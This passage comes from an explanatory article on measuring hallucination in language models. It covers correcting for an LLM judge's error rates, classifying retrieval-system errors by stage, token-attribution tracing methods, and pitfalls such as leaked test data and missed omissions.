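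Errors by the judge matter most when the models being tested make few errors. Take 10,000 answers with a true error rate of 5 percent, and a judge that catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound answers:

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 400 |
| Sound | 9,500 | 475 |
| Total | 10,000 | 875 |

The judge flags 8.75 percent of the answers, and only 400 of the 875 flagged answers, or 46 percent, are wrong. A tester who knows how often the judge errs can recover the true rate:

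true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05.

The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. A tester who wrongly assumed a false alarm rate of 7 percent would calculate a true error rate of 2.4 percent, and one who wrongly assumed 3 percent would calculate 7.5 percent. People therefore have to check samples of both the answers the judge approved and those it flagged. They should do this separately for each model, because judges tend to favor their own output. Using judges from two companies reduces this bias, but Google and OpenAI models still help grade their own companies' entries on the FACTS leaderboard.

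*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular specialized detectors on answers based on retrieved text and found that a plain model judge was competitive with them. All had ample room for improvement. Mistakes in the human labels also made detection worse, so a larger set of examples doesn't necessarily help if they are carelessly labeled.

### Sorting errors by type

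An error rate alone doesn't tell developers what to repair. Leung and colleagues, who presented their work at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, sorted the errors of a retrieval system into 16 types. Their classifier divided the 832 wrong answers, out of 3,108 to English questions about subjects such as finance, law and medicine, as follows:

| Stage | Types of error | Wrong answers |
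|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Chunks too small; chunks too large; a cut between linked statements | 239 |
| Search | Needed chunk missed; chunks only loosely relevant; keywords match but meaning doesn't | 262 |
| Ranking | Needed chunk dropped; irrelevant chunk kept | 59 |
| Answer | Failure to decline; invention; reliance on learned knowledge; missing details; misinterpretation; answer to another question; wrong order of events; wrong numbers | 272 |

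Misinterpretation accounted for 178 of the 272 errors at the answer stage, and invention for only 34. Not all 272 are context errors. In one example classed as answering another question, the user asked for the facts of a defendant's crimes and the model gave the defendant's sentence, which is closer to an intent error.

The classifier checks the stages of the system in reverse order. If enough of the needed chunks reached the model, the classifier assigns the error to the answer stage. If the search found them but the ranking dropped them, it assigns the error to the ranking. Otherwise, a model checks whether the correct chunks mention the main concepts in the question. If they do, the error is assigned to the search; if not, it is assigned to the chunking. This method takes less compute than rerunning every question with a different context, but it requires knowing which passages contain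 the answer.

The researchers checked 406 of the answers by hand and confirmed that 377, or 93 percent, were wrong. The classifier's labels were much less accurate. It identified the right type of error for only 40.3 percent of these answers and the right stage for 57.8 percent, not far above the 43 percent it would have scored by always choosing the search stage. When the classifier attributed an error to the model, people agreed in only 62 of 122 cases. One reason may be that the people looked for the earliest fault in the system, whereas the classifier starts at the end.

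Consistent labels aren't necessarily correct. The classifier chose the type of each error ten times and took the most common result. All ten choices agreed for 388 of the 832 errors, but the classifier's accuracy was only 40.3 percent.

The mix of errors also depends on the test. The classifier found no chunking errors on a second set of questions, about Wikipedia articles, because people had already selected self-contained passages for that set. This result doesn't show that chunking is safe for a company that cuts up its own contracts.

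### Tracing which passage a model used

A judge can compare an answer with the source but can't see which passage the model relied on. Tracing methods try to find out by scoring each token in the context for its influence on the answer, and software can then highlight the highest-scoring tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to calculate these scores, including removing a token and measuring how much the model's output changes, calculating how sensitive the output is to the token's internal representation, and using the attention weights. Sun warns that an explanation can be persuasive without matching what the model did.

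To test tracing methods, researchers need answers whose source they know. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, a study that a journal accepted in 2026, used passages that contradict what models learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a football club from Newport in Wales, in Ankara. If a model answers "Ankara", it must have taken this from the passage, so a good method should rank that word near the top. The researchers scored each method by the average of

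1 / rank of the answer token,

which is 1 if the method always ranks the token first. With one passage, removing tokens typically scored 0.175. The best method, which the researchers developed themselves, scored 0.345. It picks the attention head that most favors the model's answer over the alternative and highlights the tokens to which that head attends. A score of 0.345 could mean that the answer token usually ranked about third, or that it came first a third of the time and far down the list otherwise.

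The researchers also examined 200 cases in which a model had copied its answer from the passage but the five highest-ranked tokens didn't include that answer. Some of those tokens were words such as "The", some were names near the answer, and others came from the question. Because the sample contained only failures, it shows how the rankings go wrong but not how often.

With two long passages, a highlight could even point to the wrong one. Methods that removed tokens or measured sensitivity tended to favor the later passage, while attention-based methods favored the earlier one. In the Orrin packet, one of these methods might highlight the annual report even though the model took the profit figure from the correction. All the models had at most 7 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the results may not apply to long answers from larger models.

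Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, ask a narrower question: why did the model write one token instead of a better one? If it gives Orrin's profit as 5,100, for example, the wrong token might be "5" and the better one "4". The method starts from the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens,

difference = score("5") − score("4"),

and works backwards through the model to divide this difference among the tokens of the context. A large positive share for the "5,100" in the table would suggest that the old figure drew the model away from the correction.

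Many failures can't be attributed to a single token. Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures on tests of mathematics, programming, following instructions and using tools. They looked for cases in which replacing one token put the model back on a correct path and the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. Only about a fifth of the failures met both conditions, ranging from 17 percent in the test of tool use to 41 percent in mathematics. Even among these, only some of the traces were informative. Tracing can suggest an explanation for a particular error, but it can't yet replace rerunning the question with a changed context.

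### What distorts the results

An error type's share of all errors is easy to mistake for how often it occurs. After Leung and colleagues improved their system, misinterpretations fell from 178 to 164, or from 5.7 to 5.3 percent of the questions. Their share of all errors rose from 21 to 31 percent only because other errors fell faster.

Questions that a model can answer without the context hide its reading errors. In the example with 60, 80 and 90 percent, suppose the model answers 50 of the 100 questions correctly with no documents, and still gets those right in every other version. Of the remaining 50 questions, it answers 10 correctly with the full context and 30 with just the needed passages. On these questions, which require reading, accuracy is 20 and 60 percent instead of 60 and 80, and the gap is 40 points instead of 20. The comparison therefore needs a run without any documents.

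Leaked test data can also raise scores. A model that saw the questions and answers in training may recall an answer that it couldn't have found in the document. Vectara keeps its articles private, and FACTS publishes only some of its examples. A model that does much better on the public examples than on the private ones has probably benefited from a leak or from tuning to the test. The main FACTS table averages the two sets, so it doesn't show this difference. Even when examples are private, developers can train models to write in a style that judges approve of.

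Claim checks also miss omissions, because they examine only what the answer contains. A summary of the Orrin packet that gives the right revenue and profit but leaves out Brandt's warning would get full marks. FACTS Grounding's rule against evasive answers might not catch the omission, since the summary addresses the request.

To detect omissions, a tester needs a list of the facts that a good answer must include. The FACTS test on images uses lists that people wrote for each question, and it scores coverage separately from contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the essential facts in 67.7 percent of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8 percent, but did both in only 46.9 percent. GPT-5 included the essential facts less often (59.9 percent) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7 percent), so which of the two models ranks higher depends on which score is used.
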